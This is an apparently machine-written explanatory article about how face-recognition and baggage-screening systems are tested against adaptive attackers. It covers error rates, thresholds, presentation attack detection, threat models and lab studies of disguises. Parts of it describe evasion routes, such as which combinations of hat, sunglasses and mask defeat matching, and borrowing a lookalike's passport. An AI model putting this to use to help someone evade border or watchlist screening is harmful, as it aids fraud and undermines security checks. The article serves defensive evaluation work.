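# Testing and revising face and image screening systems against adversaries who adapt

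## How image-recognition screening works and how its errors are counted

Image-recognition screening uses cameras or scanners, and software that interprets their images, to decide who or what may pass a checkpoint. Border agencies use it to check that a passport belongs to the traveller carrying it. Police forces and venues use it to look for wanted or banned people in a crowd. Banks use it to check customers who open accounts by phone, and airports use it to find weapons and explosives in bags. A screening system consists of the camera or scanner, the software, the threshold (the score at which the system switches from one decision to the other), the officer who handles the cases the software refers, and the procedure the officer follows.

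Nearly everyone who goes through screening wants only to pass it. A few people want to defeat it, and some of these are adaptive adversaries, who change their method in response to what the system does. The system makes mistakes about both groups, and these mistakes have different names and consequences and happen at different steps.

### One traveller, step by step

A traveller arriving in Britain may use an eGate, an automated barrier that does the job of a passport desk. *About Face*, a paper from the Immigration Law Practitioners' Association (ILPA), explains that the gate usually reads the passport's chip and matches the biometric details on it against the person standing in front of the screen.

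A camera captures one or more pictures. Software finds the face in the picture, then crops and straightens it (face detection), and a quality check looks for blur, deep shadow, a turned head or something covering the face. If the picture is poor, the gate tries again or sends the traveller to an officer. The UK government's *Guide to faster travel through the UK border* tells people to take off hats, headphones and sunglasses when they reach passport control, which helps prevent some of these problems before the camera takes a picture. A picture rejected at this stage is never compared, so it can't count as a wrong comparison. A vendor can therefore improve its published error rates by rejecting more pictures, so a buyer should also ask how many were rejected.

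The next step is presentation attack detection (PAD), in which software or hardware decides whether the camera is looking at a presentation attack. A presentation attack is an attempt to defeat the system's policy by showing the camera an artefact or an altered appearance. Printed photos and silicone masks are two attack types. The international standard defines an attack by its intent, requiring that the person act "in a fashion intended to interfere with system policy" (quoted in Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, a test of 82 PAD algorithms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology).

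Passive PAD uses only the picture, often without the traveller noticing. Active PAD requires the traveller to do something, such as blink or turn their head. Some devices add sensors that an ordinary camera lacks, such as near-infrared or depth sensors. Ngan and colleagues note that in some countries the equipment at the control point may include no PAD hardware, so a remote server has to run PAD on the image it receives. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera by feeding a digital image or video into the system in place of the camera's signal, so a PAD step designed to detect paper edges and silicone may have nothing to detect.

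If PAD accepts the picture, a neural network converts the face into a template, typically a list of a few hundred numbers, designed so that two photos of the same person give similar lists. The system does the same with the photo from the passport chip, then compares the two templates to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches the threshold and the traveller passes the other checks, the gate opens.

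If the gate stays shut, the traveller goes to the operator, a Border Force officer. The government's page on *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)* gives common reasons for this, many of which have nothing to do with faces. For example, the gate may have found no electronic travel permission linked to the passport, or the officer may need to check the document. Some travellers are therefore sent to the officer even though their faces matched, so the number of referrals is a poor measure of recognition errors.

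### Verification, watchlist search and two kinds of attacker

The eGate check is one-to-one verification. The traveller claims an identity by presenting a passport, and the system compares the traveller's face with one stored photo. In a watchlist search, nobody claims an identity. A camera captures everyone who passes, and the software compares each face with every face on a stored list. The British government now uses watchlist searches in immigration enforcement, under rules on watchlists and accuracy thresholds that McConvey (2026) reported in October in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*.

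Attackers may try to impersonate someone else or to evade recognition, and each goal depends on a different error. An impersonator tries to be recognised as a particular other person, such as the rightful owner of a borrowed passport. This requires a false match, in which the software declares two different people the same. Someone on a watchlist who wants to evade recognition needs a false non-match, in which the software fails to match a face to the same person's stored photo. A person who enrols a second time under a new name needs the same error in the search for duplicates. A wanted man with a borrowed passport may need both errors, a false match at the gate and a false non-match from the camera in the hall.

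Four rates describe these mistakes.

| Rate | What evaluators count | Whom the error helps |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | Share of comparisons between two different people that reach the comparison threshold | An impersonator at a verification gate |
| False non-match rate | Share of comparisons between a person and that person's own photo that fall below it | An evader in a watchlist search |
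| Missed-attack rate (APCER, for attack presentation classification error rate) | Share of presentation attacks that PAD accepts as genuine | Impersonators and evaders |
| False-alarm rate (BPCER, for bona fide presentation classification error rate) | Share of genuine presentations that PAD flags as attacks | Nobody; it costs honest people time |

Each rate has its own denominator. A false-alarm rate of 1% means that PAD stops one in a hundred honest travellers, not that 1% of its alarms are false. The two figures can be very different.

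Watchlist searches need one more piece of arithmetic, because every passer-by faces many comparisons. If the false match rate for a single comparison is f and the list holds N faces, the chance that an innocent person matches somebody on it is

1 − (1 − f)^N, which is close to N × f when that product is small.

With a false match rate of one in a million and 10,000 faces on the watchlist, about 1% of passers-by who aren't on the list will set off an alert. This estimate treats the comparisons as independent, which isn't quite true because a man in his twenties will resemble other men in their twenties, but it gives the right order of magnitude. A false match rate that is very good for a gate can therefore produce too many false alerts at a watchlist camera.

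### What the threshold does

No threshold removes both kinds of error as long as the scores of the two groups overlap. Raising the comparison threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, and lowering it does the reverse. At a verification gate, a higher threshold makes impersonation harder but also rejects more honest travellers whose photos are old or badly lit. In a watchlist search, a higher threshold means fewer innocent people are stopped, but it also makes evasion easier. Whether raising the threshold improves security therefore depends on which of the two jobs the system is doing. A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, which leads the operator to raise the threshold and makes the people on the list easier to miss.

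PAD has its own threshold. The algorithms that Ngan and colleagues tested gave each picture a score between −1 (certainly genuine) and +1 (certainly an attack), so a higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed attacks. They report two measures for each algorithm. The first is the share of attacks missed when the false-alarm rate is fixed at 1%. They recommend it where the owner must avoid turning away many honest people and fraud is rare or causes little loss, such as at an eGate. The second is the false-alarm rate when the missed-attack rate is fixed at 1%. It suits access to a bank account, where a single fraud costs a lot and a customer can try again. No single figure describes a PAD product's accuracy, because both error rates depend on the threshold the owner chooses.

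### Getting past two checks

An impersonator who uses a mask or a photo has to get past PAD and also has to match the victim. Passing only one is failure. The chance of success is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(PAD accepts) × P(comparison matches, given that PAD accepted).

If PAD misses 5% of attacks and 60% of those also match, 3% of attacks get past the software. An operator may still catch some of these, but if the gate opens, the attacker may never meet an operator.

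The chance that an attack succeeds is the share of attacks that presentation attack detection (PAD) misses, multiplied by the match rate among those missed attacks. The false match rate is the wrong choice for the second number, because evaluators usually measure it on pairs of people who make no effort to look alike, while a mask modelled on the victim is made to resemble them. The match rate for all attacks can also mislead. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 1,000 attempts consist of 900 detailed masks and 100 attempts with light make-up. The masks match the victim 80% of the time, but PAD accepts only 2% of them, or 18. The make-up matches only 10% of the time, but PAD accepts 32 of the 100. PAD has therefore missed 50 attacks, or 5%, and 73% of all the attempts would have matched. Multiplying those percentages gives 3.65%, but the true figure is under 1.8%, because most of the attacks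 PAD missed used make-up, which rarely matched. If the most skilled attackers were good at both evading PAD and matching the victim, the product could instead be too low. The only reliable way to get the joint figure is to run attacks against the complete system and count how many succeed.

For an evader, the second factor is the chance of a false non-match, given that PAD accepted. If a watchlist camera has no PAD, the first factor is 1.

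Object recognition follows the same scheme with fewer parts. A baggage X-ray machine or a weapons detector captures an image, and software marks and scores regions that resemble a prohibited item. Regions that score above a threshold raise an alarm, and an operator looks at the screen or opens the bag. Impersonation doesn't arise because the system verifies no identity, so the smuggler is always in the evader's position, trying to get an item missed. The owner still trades missed items against false alarms by moving the threshold.

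### An example checkpoint

Error rates are easier to judge when applied to a specific number of people. Suppose a checkpoint screens 50,000 travellers a day and encounters one attacker every ten days on average. Its presentation attack detection (PAD) has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a missed-attack rate of 5%. These assumed rates are optimistic for several attack types.

Every day PAD flags about 1% of 50,000 honest travellers, or 500 people. Attackers arrive once every ten days on average, and PAD catches 95% of them, so it raises a true alarm about once every ten and a half days. In that time it also raises about 5,300 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 5,300 is true. An officer who clears every flagged traveller without checking will be right more than 99.98% of the time, and people who almost never see a real case tend to get worse at spotting one.

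Presentation attack detection (PAD) misses one attacker every 200 days on average, and an impersonator who gets past it still has to match the face of the person they are impersonating.

Moving the threshold changes the balance of errors but doesn't fix it. The table assumes that the scores of honest travellers and of attackers follow bell curves of equal width, positioned so that the second row matches the example checkpoint. Real scores may not fit these curves.

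| False-alarm rate | Missed-attack rate | False alarms a day | PAD misses one attacker every | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 2,500 | 1,000 days | about 25,000 |
| 1% | 5% | 500 | 200 days | about 5,300 |
| 0.1% | 19% | 50 | 53 days | about 620 |
| 0.01% | 40% | 5 | 25 days | about 83 |

Even in the last row, where PAD misses two attackers in five, nearly 99% of alarms are false. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about two in a million for half the alarms to be true while PAD still caught 95% of attackers.

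The share of alarms that are true depends on how rare attackers are. At an online sign-up service that also handles 50,000 people a day, 1% of them attackers, the same detector raises 475 true alarms and 495 false ones, so nearly half of its alarms are true. A border agency can therefore learn almost nothing from a supplier's figure for the share of true alarms at a bank.

### Where these systems stand in late 2026

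Face checks are now routine at US borders. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has verified more than a billion travellers by face and detected 600,000 people who overstayed (El Imparcial, *CBP verifica la identidad de más de mil millones de viajeros*, 2026). Since 26 December 2025, a federal rule has let the agency collect face images from all non-citizens on entry and exit at airports, land ports and seaports (summarised in MIT's *DHS Announces Final Rule to Implement Biometric Entry/Exit Program*). Exit checks were still a pilot at 57 airports in October 2025 (Nextgov, *CBP expands facial recognition for non-citizens at borders*, 2025), but by July 2026 they covered "a substantial percentage" of international departure gates (EB5 Insights, *CBP expands biometric exit controls*, 2026). Vehicle screening and exit checks at land crossings remain incomplete (McConvey, *Land crossings remain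 the missing link in US biometric border system*, 2026).

The European Union's Entry/Exit System replaces passport stamps with face and fingerprint records for short-stay visitors from outside the EU. It started on 12 October 2025 and became fully operational on 10 April 2026, according to the European Commission's *Entry/Exit System* page. In August, however, Macdonald (2026) reported in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* that authorities were switching the system off, and collecting no biometrics, when passenger numbers overwhelmed it. In September, EU officials informally let nine countries postpone full biometric checks indefinitely, according to Liang (2026) in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*. The nine include France, Germany and Italy, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Lets Nine Schengen Countries Delay Full EES Biometric Checks*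 (2026). At the start of December, the travel industry was still calling the queues "unacceptable", Cudahy (2026) reported in *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says*.

A screening system that is off counts as missing every attack, and the only remaining check is the officer's own comparison of face and passport. If the biometric step at the example checkpoint were off for a tenth of the travellers, the missed-attack rate would rise from 5% to 14.5% for attackers who arrive at random. It would be 100% for attackers who wait for the long queue, when the step is off.

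The published totals also don't show how well these systems catch impostors. The Connexion's *EES* article reports that 43,728 people have been refused entry to the Schengen area since the launch, out of around 110 million who crossed the external borders. More than half of those refused lacked a sufficient reason for the trip or had plans that would exceed their permitted stay, which an officer can establish without a camera. The American overstays are likewise found mostly by comparing dates, once the system has identified who has left. A missed-attack rate can't be calculated from these figures because they count successful impostors as ordinary travellers.

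Britain has over 290 eGates at 15 air and rail ports (*Guide to faster travel through the UK border*) and is converting them so that eligible travellers needn't present a passport. The new gates photograph people as they approach and check the picture against travel, immigration and passport data (LADbible, *13 UK airports where Brits will soon no longer need to use*, 2026). After a three-week trial at Manchester Airport in October 2025 (Biometric Update, *UK completes passport-free border trial with biometric e-gates*), they went live at East Midlands Airport, and Burt (2026) expects them across the country by early 2027 (*Amadeus confirmed as supplier for UK contactless biometric border gates*).

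That makes verification more like search. A traveller who presents no passport has claimed no identity, so unless a booking or some other record supplies one, the software has to find the right person among many stored photos. A false match with any of them could then open the gate. At a false match rate of one in a million and with 5,000 expected arrivals on file, a stranger who made no effort at disguise would have about a 0.5% chance of matching somebody, compared with one in a million at a gate that reads a passport. An operator can offset the added risk with a stricter threshold, but this would send more honest travellers to the desk.

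CBP wants to screen travellers without making them stop. In September, *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals* (Kimery, 2026) reported that the agency was seeking equipment to capture faces in motion. Its present portals for Global Entry, a programme for pre-approved travellers, make people stop and line up with the camera. By October the agency was also testing walk-through recognition for people leaving by land (Kimery, 2026, *CBP tests walk-through facial recognition for long-elusive land-border biometric exit*). A moving face is harder to photograph well than a still one, which affects the quality check first. Keeping that check strict will stop many of the people the design was supposed to keep moving, while relaxing it will pass blurrier, more oblique faces on to PAD and comparison, where thresholds chosen for people standing still will no longer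 give the intended error rates.

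## Setting out who will try to get past the system and what they can do

A system's owner needs an idea of who will attack it and how before choosing a threshold or deciding whether a gate can run without an officer beside it. Security engineers write this down as a threat model, a description of the attackers a system has to withstand and their goals, knowledge and abilities. Test results mean little without one, since a gate that stops teenagers with printed photos may not stop a smuggling ring.

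*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives a good list of questions for writing a threat model. It criticises work in its authors' own field. Researchers had found that software could mislabel an image after changes to its pixels too small for a person to notice. Well over fifty papers had then studied defences against such changes, many of them in the name of security. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attacker would need to make such a change, and couldn't find a convincing one. Real attackers had far more freedom than the researchers had assumed, and often had an easier way to get past the system.

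### Five questions about the attacker

A description of the attacker should start with their goal. A targeted attack succeeds only if the software makes one specific mistake, while an untargeted attack succeeds if it makes any mistake. Impersonating a passport's owner is targeted, and evading a watchlist is untargeted. Getting through a passport-free gate falls in between, since the attacker can match any expected arrival.

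It is also useful to ask whether the attacker needs the software to make a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a suggestion that drivers might doctor a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. People can review the photos, and a misreading would guarantee a review, so a driver would do better to obscure the plate so that the reviewer can't read it either. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) applies a similar test to published "real-world" attacks, based on whether the attacker would have to pass up an easier route to the same end and whether the defender could largely prevent the attack with ordinary measures outside machine learning.

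An attacker may know everything about the system or almost nothing. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls attacks with full knowledge white-box, those with minimal knowledge black-box, and those in between grey-box. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, divides the range more finely, by whether the attacker knows which algorithm the software uses, knows the numbers it has learned, can submit trial pictures, and sees only the decision or also the score. An attacker learns less from a gate that only opens or stays shut than from an app that displays a percentage.

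Keeping the software secret gives little protection, because an attacker can build a substitute system, develop an attack on it and then try that attack on the real one. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) used this method in *FaceSec* against five publicly available face recognition systems. Their simulated attacker knew the training photos, the neural network's design (its architecture), both or neither. Knowing the architecture helped significantly more than knowing the photos. They altered digital images rather than real faces, so the result may not fully apply to attacks made in front of a camera. It does suggest that an owner should worry about attackers who can identify the product, and even more about those who can buy a copy.

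Researchers disagree about how much knowledge and access a threat model should give the attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) argues that any convincing threat model must at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method and submit trial inputs. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry and concludes that research is often too generous to the attacker, notably in the number of trial inputs it allows. The two positions are easy to reconcile for a screening system. Its owner should assume that the attacker knows the design, because a leak can't be undone, but should also assume a realistic number of tries, because each try at an airport gate, for example, requires a trip.

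The next question is what the attacker can put in front of the camera or scanner. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five classes of input.

| Class | What the attacker may present | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | An image they didn't choose, changed so slightly that no person can detect it | Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing one |
| Content-preserving perturbation | An image they didn't choose, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped so that software doesn't recognise the broadcast |
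| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | A disguised visitor walking past guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam that still delivers its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A face shown to a stolen phone |

Most physical disguises count as non-suspicious input rather than perturbations, because a perturbation is measured from a starting image, and a camera at a door has none when the face arrives already disguised. The disguise can change the wearer's usual looks by any amount, as long as no guard recognises it as a disguise. The attacker must also be able to make and wear it, a limit that Gilmer and colleagues treat separately from the five classes. A passport check is stricter, because the officer must also judge that the face resembles the passport photo.

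A smuggler's bag is content-constrained, since it has to contain the weapon whatever else is in it.

The outcome also depends on who moves first. If attackers settle on a method first and don't change it, the defender can collect examples and train on them, and Goodfellow thinks the defender usually wins. If the defender moves first, attackers can fit their method to the finished system, a problem he calls "extremely difficult". The owner of a screening system nearly always moves first, because the gate stays in public use for years. Retraining the software on last year's masks lets the owner move second, but only against people who still use those masks.

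The last question is whether the attacker can make repeated attempts. Accuracy is ordinarily measured as if errors were independent chance events, but Goodfellow points out that an attacker can search for a single input that causes a mistake and then present it every time. Repetition can also favour the system's owner if failed attempts have consequences. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a social media site might ban someone at the first attempt to upload a forbidden picture, which leaves that person little chance to learn from the failure.

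### A banned group with one member to get inside

In Gilmer and colleagues' best case for screening, a group of people is banned from an area. Cameras throughout the area check faces against a watchlist that includes every member of the group. Guards patrol the area and stand at its entrances. They don't know every banned person by sight, but they make sure the face of everyone who enters is visible, and they watch for suspicious behaviour. The group succeeds if any one member gets in.

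That goal already gives the group an advantage, because it can choose whom to send. It can pick the member the system is most likely to miss, so the system's average miss rate understates its chances. Someone whose watchlist photo is blurred or fifteen years old may need no disguise. Gilmer and colleagues call the general form of this a test set attack, in which the attacker alters nothing and hopes the software will make a mistake anyway. Many of the defences they reviewed made ordinary errors more common, and so made this simplest attack easier.

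The chosen member may also wear any disguise that leaves the face mostly uncovered and looks real to a guard. Without PAD, the software can compare faces with those on file but can't detect a false nose. The guards might spot one, but they don't know whose face to look for. Sending them the watchlist photo with each alert would help them judge the alerts, but it wouldn't help them catch someone the software missed, because there would be no alert.

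The cameras cover the whole area and not just the door, so the disguise has to work from many angles for the whole visit, which rules out tricks that succeed only one time in ten. On the other hand, if the only penalty is being turned away, members can take turns at the entrance and find out which of them the cameras miss. If nobody watches the cameras or the doors, the attacker no longer has to look normal, and Gilmer and colleagues would class the input as unconstrained.

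### A prosthetic or patterned glasses

The banned group only has to go unrecognised, but at a checkpoint that admits listed people, an attacker has to pass for one of them. Researchers have shown that glasses printed with special patterns can make software accept the wearer as somebody else. The glasses leave the wearer's own face visible, though, so a guard who compares it with the photo that the software retrieved will see two different people. Gilmer and colleagues argue that a real attacker, given the option, would prefer a high-quality prosthetic disguise, which could fool the guard as well.

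This argument depends on the guard making that comparison. Gilmer and colleagues accept that if the guard doesn't, the attacker only has to avoid looking suspicious, and a pair of glasses may be enough. At an unattended gate, the prosthetic loses its main advantage, but it still takes skill to make and exposes more artificial material to PAD. Designing the glasses requires either the software or a good substitute, and a pattern designed on a substitute may fail at the real gate. So without a guard, the argument no longer shows which of the two is better. An attacker might well choose neither and instead borrow a passport from someone who looks similar, which requires no craft or computing.

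What is known of real attacks also suggests that attackers use simple methods. The title of Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, refers to the calculation that researchers use to design such patterns. In a later talk, Apruzzese (2023) reported that they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples. This is weak evidence about gates, because a successful impostor may go unrecorded.

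### How evaluators grade the effort an attack takes

Security laboratories score comparisons of this sort using points. Many work under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, and grade attacks by attack potential. Busch (2024) gives the standard definition of attack potential as a measure of the capability to attack a product given the attacker's "knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation". ISO/IEC's *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020) applies the scheme to PAD and has been due for revision since March 2026.

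The general scheme adds up points for five factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, equipment and access (which evaluators call the window of opportunity). In *On security evaluation of fingerprint recognition systems*, Henniger, Scheuermann and Kniess scored some example attacks. Making a copy from a given fingerprint image scored 8 points, or "Basic": 1 for up to a week's work, 3 for proficiency and 4 for specialised equipment. Getting past a fake-finger detector scored 22 points, or "High", 13 of them for expertise and inside knowledge.

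Henniger and colleagues score an attack with several steps by its hardest step, and a system by the easiest attack on it. A defence against one attack may therefore add little to the system's score. Without a detector, using a copied fingerprint scored 14, because obtaining a usable print was the hardest step. A detector raises that to 22. But an attacker could instead rely on a chance match between two real fingers, which scored between 14 and 20 depending on the false match rate, so among the attacks they scored, the detector adds at most 6 points to the system's score, and possibly none.

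With an error rate of 5 in 10,000, an attacker would need to try impersonating an estimated 5,990 people for a 95% chance of a false match. Faces make it easier to search for a match, because anyone can judge a likeness from photos before going near a gate.

CEN's draft standard *European requirements for biometric products* (2024) gives separate scores for preparing an attack and carrying it out. It also adds how hard it is to obtain the victim's biometric and how closely anyone is watching, two factors that matter a great deal for faces. The last column of the table applies the draft's points to an invented case in which someone wears a mask of a stranger at an unattended gate.

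| Factor | Points for preparing | Points for carrying out | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0–10 | 0–10 | 6 + 3 |
| Expertise | 0–7 | 0–6 | 2 + 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0–6 | 0–5 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | 0–6 | 0–10 | 2 + 0 |
| Access to the product | 0–4 | 0–4 | 2 + 0 |
| Access to the victim's biometric | 0–8 | 0–8 | 0 + 0 |
| Scrutiny | 0–2 | 0–3 | 0 + 0 |
| Total | | | 12 + 5 = 17 |

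A total of 17 falls in the draft's "Basic" grade, which covers 10 to 19. If a trained operator watches the gate remotely and briefly, the wearer's attack scores 3 more points, which raises the grade to "Enhanced Basic". If a guard stands close and checks thoroughly, the evaluator may mark the attack "not practical", whatever its other scores. These ratings roughly quantify Gilmer and colleagues' point about guards. Computing time hardly affects the total, since anything under an hour scores zero. This fits the view in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

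The total can overstate how well a system resists organised attackers. In the invented case, 12 of the 17 points are for preparation. If someone sells the finished method, each buyer faces only the remaining 5, too few for the system to earn any grade. Tekampe, Merle and colleagues (2014), in *Description of metrics for the evaluation of vulnerabilities to direct attacks*, describe the extreme case, a "golden fake" that defeats a given scanner almost every time. A system that recognises 99% of fakes may still be open to one. They also advise evaluators to score every plausible combination of attacker and method and keep the lowest total, because a patient amateur and a quick professional might reach the same result at different scores. Points for equipment can also mislead. BSI, which commented on the draft, noted that an attacker needn't own expensive machinery when a public service can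 make a sophisticated mask to order.

Accomplices can also distort attack scores. CEN's draft gives 8 points in each phase when capturing the biometric requires the target's full cooperation, on the sensible assumption that victims don't cooperate. But a person who lends out a passport does cooperate, so those points overstate the difficulty of the attack. Biometrics iTC (2023), a group that writes biometric test requirements, recorded a related error in which a fingerprint attack had earned its "Basic" score of 8 on the assumption of an uncooperative target, although the instructions for the attack required a cooperative one.

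A buyer should also ask whether the grade covers evasion. TÜV Informationstechnik (2010), a German testing company, presented a definition of spoofing for Common Criteria work that expressly excluded disguise. Under CEN's draft, the specification for each type of product can cover impostors, people hiding their identity, or both. A certificate that covers only impostors is little evidence that a watchlist camera will catch people hiding their identity.

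### Four settings compared

Tekampe and colleagues consider presentation attacks difficult, and hence unlikely, at closely supervised airport gates, but consider unsupervised portable devices much more exposed. The rest of this table comes from reasoning about how each system works, and a system's owner should correct it with local facts.

| Setting | Goal | Feedback | Tries | Cost of being caught | Cheapest plausible route |
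|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street watchlist camera | Go unmatched | A stop, or nothing | Every walk past, until a stop | Arrest if wanted, removal if banned | Avoid the camera, or cover the face with ordinary clothing |
| Passport gate | Match one passport photo | The gate opens, or an officer takes over | One or a few a journey | Questioning, loss of the passport, possible prosecution | A similar-looking person's genuine passport |
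| Selfie check at home | Match a victim, or open an account under a false name | Prompt acceptance or rejection, sometimes with a hint | Many, across accounts and companies | Usually a rejected application | A real person who takes the check for money or under false pretences |
| Baggage X-ray | Get an item missed | Whether staff open the bag | Many with harmless bags, few with the item | A delay, or arrest if the item is there | A way in that avoids the scanner |

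A wanted man who walks past a street camera without being stopped learns very little. The software may have missed him, but the camera may also have been off, or his photo may not have been on the list. He can't refine a disguise from that, and one correct match may end his attempts. A system owner concerned about him should consider where the cameras are and which side streets they miss before considering patterned glasses meant to fool the software. A banned football supporter poses a different problem at the same camera, because he can be caught a few times and keep learning.

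An attacker gets a clearer answer at the passport gate, though still a noisy one, since the gate refers travellers to an officer for many reasons besides their faces. If the attempt fails, the officer has both the traveller and the passport. This discourages elaborate trial and error and favours methods that would also pass human inspection, as Gilmer and colleagues would predict. The most likely impostor is therefore someone who resembles the passport's owner, perhaps a relative with the owner's consent. PAD can't help here because the impostor is showing a real, unaltered face, so detection depends on the comparison threshold and the officer. The attacker can also choose the day, and may wait for queues like those that led European authorities to switch off their biometric checks.

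An attacker working from home has nearly every advantage. If no person reviews the pictures, the input is unconstrained, and the attack scores zero for scrutiny in CEN's draft. It also scores zero for obtaining a face, which the draft treats as easy to find online. The attacker loses little with each rejection and may learn from it. A limit of five tries per account doesn't stop someone who has a hundred accounts or who practises on another company that uses the same product, so the owner also has to count tries per device and per face. The owner needs test evidence for both injection and presentation attacks, because the draft for ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* leaves presentation attack testing to other standards. A laboratory could therefore pass a product against injected video without ever showing it a mask.

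Someone planning to carry a weapon through baggage screening can first test the system at little risk with lawful bags. If a lawful bag is searched, they lose a few minutes and learn something about what attracts attention, whereas the same search with a weapon inside leads to arrest. Staff can make these tests less informative by opening some bags at random, so that a search no longer shows that the scanner raised an alarm. But someone who can bring the weapon in through a staff entrance doesn't need to test the scanner, and a better scanner won't stop them.

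## Disguises worn on the face and what they achieve

Disguises range from a new haircut to a silicone mask that covers the whole head. Researchers have tested many kinds on volunteers, sometimes against human judges and sometimes against software. Nearly all of this work took place in laboratories, so it is better at showing which disguises work best than at predicting how often any would succeed at a border.

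### People judging disguised faces

Noyes and Jenkins (2019), in *Deliberate disguise in face identification*, let people design their own disguises. They recruited 26 volunteers, mostly young researchers at the University of York, and photographed each one trying to look unlike their own work photo (evasion) and trying to look like somebody else's (impersonation). Each volunteer impersonated two people, one who already resembled them and one of the same sex picked at random. Volunteers could change their hair, make-up or beard, but the result had to look natural, and they couldn't wear anything that a traveller would have to take off at a passport check. The best disguise of each kind won £50. The pictures are called the FAÇADE image set.

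Three groups of 30 viewers looked at 156 pairs of photos, half of them involving a disguise, and decided whether each pair showed one person or two.

| Viewers | Correct on undisguised pairs | Correct on disguised pairs | Accuracy lost to evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers who didn't know about the disguises | 95% | 77% | 35 points |
| Strangers who did know | 95% | 81% | 28 points |
| Friends and colleagues who knew | 99% | 94% | 11 points |

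Impersonation lowered accuracy by only 9 points among strangers who had not been warned, and warning strangers made no significant difference. Friends and colleagues detected almost every impersonation, but evasion still sometimes fooled them.

Impersonation fooled people less often than evasion did. Judging by the paper's averages, strangers who knew about the disguises were right about 67% of the time on evasion, 84% on impersonation of a lookalike and 90% on impersonation of a random target. Even so, they accepted about one in six lookalike impersonators, which would be a serious failure rate at a passport desk.

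Noyes and Jenkins explain why evasion is easier than impersonation by the range of appearances that a viewer associates with a person. A disguise can take someone outside their own range in many ways, but only a few changes will bring them into someone else's. Dyed hair, for example, nearly always makes a person look less like their old photo, but it helps an impersonator only if the new colour matches the target's. Friends see through disguises better because they have seen the person in many lights, moods and haircuts and know how far that person's looks can vary. A good evasion disguise takes the face outside even that range. Friends also rely more on the eyes, nose and mouth, which are harder to change than hair.

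Border officers rarely know the travellers they check, and experience doesn't seem to make up for this. Noyes and Jenkins cite a 2014 study in which trained passport officers matched unfamiliar faces no better than students did, regardless of how long the officers had been in the job. Half the pairs in Noyes and Jenkins's own experiment involved a disguise, while an officer may go years without meeting one and stop looking, which makes the officer's task harder. But an officer sees a live face and can ask questions, which makes it easier.

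### A neural network judging the same photos

*Seeing through disguise* (Noyes, Parde and colleagues, 2021) gave a face recognition network the same test. The network's accuracy on evasion pairs was no better than chance, missing about half of them. It made no mistakes on undisguised pairs. The results section also reports no mistakes on impersonation pairs, although the discussion describes performance on them as "moderately impaired".

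The network applied a threshold to similarity scores rather than guessing, despite the comparison with chance. The threshold allowed only one false match in a thousand comparisons between different people in an ordinary set of photos, and about half of the evasion disguises pushed the score below it.

The researchers then gave the network up to 20 everyday photos of each volunteer to make it familiar with their faces. Averaging the templates from each person's photos raised accuracy on evasion to 65%, but the network began to confuse people who looked alike. Training it to tell each volunteer apart from all the others raised accuracy on evasion to about 72%, compared with 87% for the volunteers' friends, and kept accuracy generally high on the other pairs.

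This suggests that a watchlist benefits from several photos of each wanted person, provided the software combines them well. Simply adding photos can reduce accuracy. In the design study described below, accuracy on undisguised faces fell by about 20% when four video frames of each person were added to the database, possibly because the extra poses made different people's entries more alike.

### Hats, sunglasses and other coverings

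In *The Emperor's New Masks*, Gibson and Smith tested what happens when people can cover their faces, which the FAÇADE volunteers couldn't do. They photographed 325 people in a fixed series of disguises and ran the pictures through a commercial system that had done well in a 2013 US government evaluation. The software is now old, but few later studies have tried the same disguises on so many people.

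The system compared each disguised picture with six clean photos of the same person, using a threshold meant to allow one false match in ten thousand. If it couldn't find a face in the picture, the researchers counted that as no match.

| Disguise | Comparisons that matched |
|---|---|
| Baseball hat | over 99% |
| False moustache | over 99% |
| Surgical mask | 73.5% |
| Dark sunglasses | 64.5% |
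| Hat and sunglasses | 30.6% |
| Sunglasses and moustache | 28.0% |
| Hat and surgical mask | 19.6% |
| Hat, sunglasses and surgical mask | 0% |

A hat or a moustache was useless alone but very effective when combined with something else. Testing one accessory at a time would miss this and make the owner too confident in the system. With the combination in the last row, the software failed at its first step, which was finding a face.

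Match rates also differed widely between groups, which the averages don't show. With the surgical mask, the system matched 24% of comparisons for Black women and 80% for white women. With a small mask around the eyes and a moustache, it matched 64% for Black women and 1% for white women. Gibson and Smith suspect that the contrast between the disguise and the wearer's skin disrupted the matching, though this doesn't explain all the differences. An attacker who can experiment will find the disguise that works best for them, so the relevant figure for security is the match rate for each group's most effective disguise, not the average across groups.

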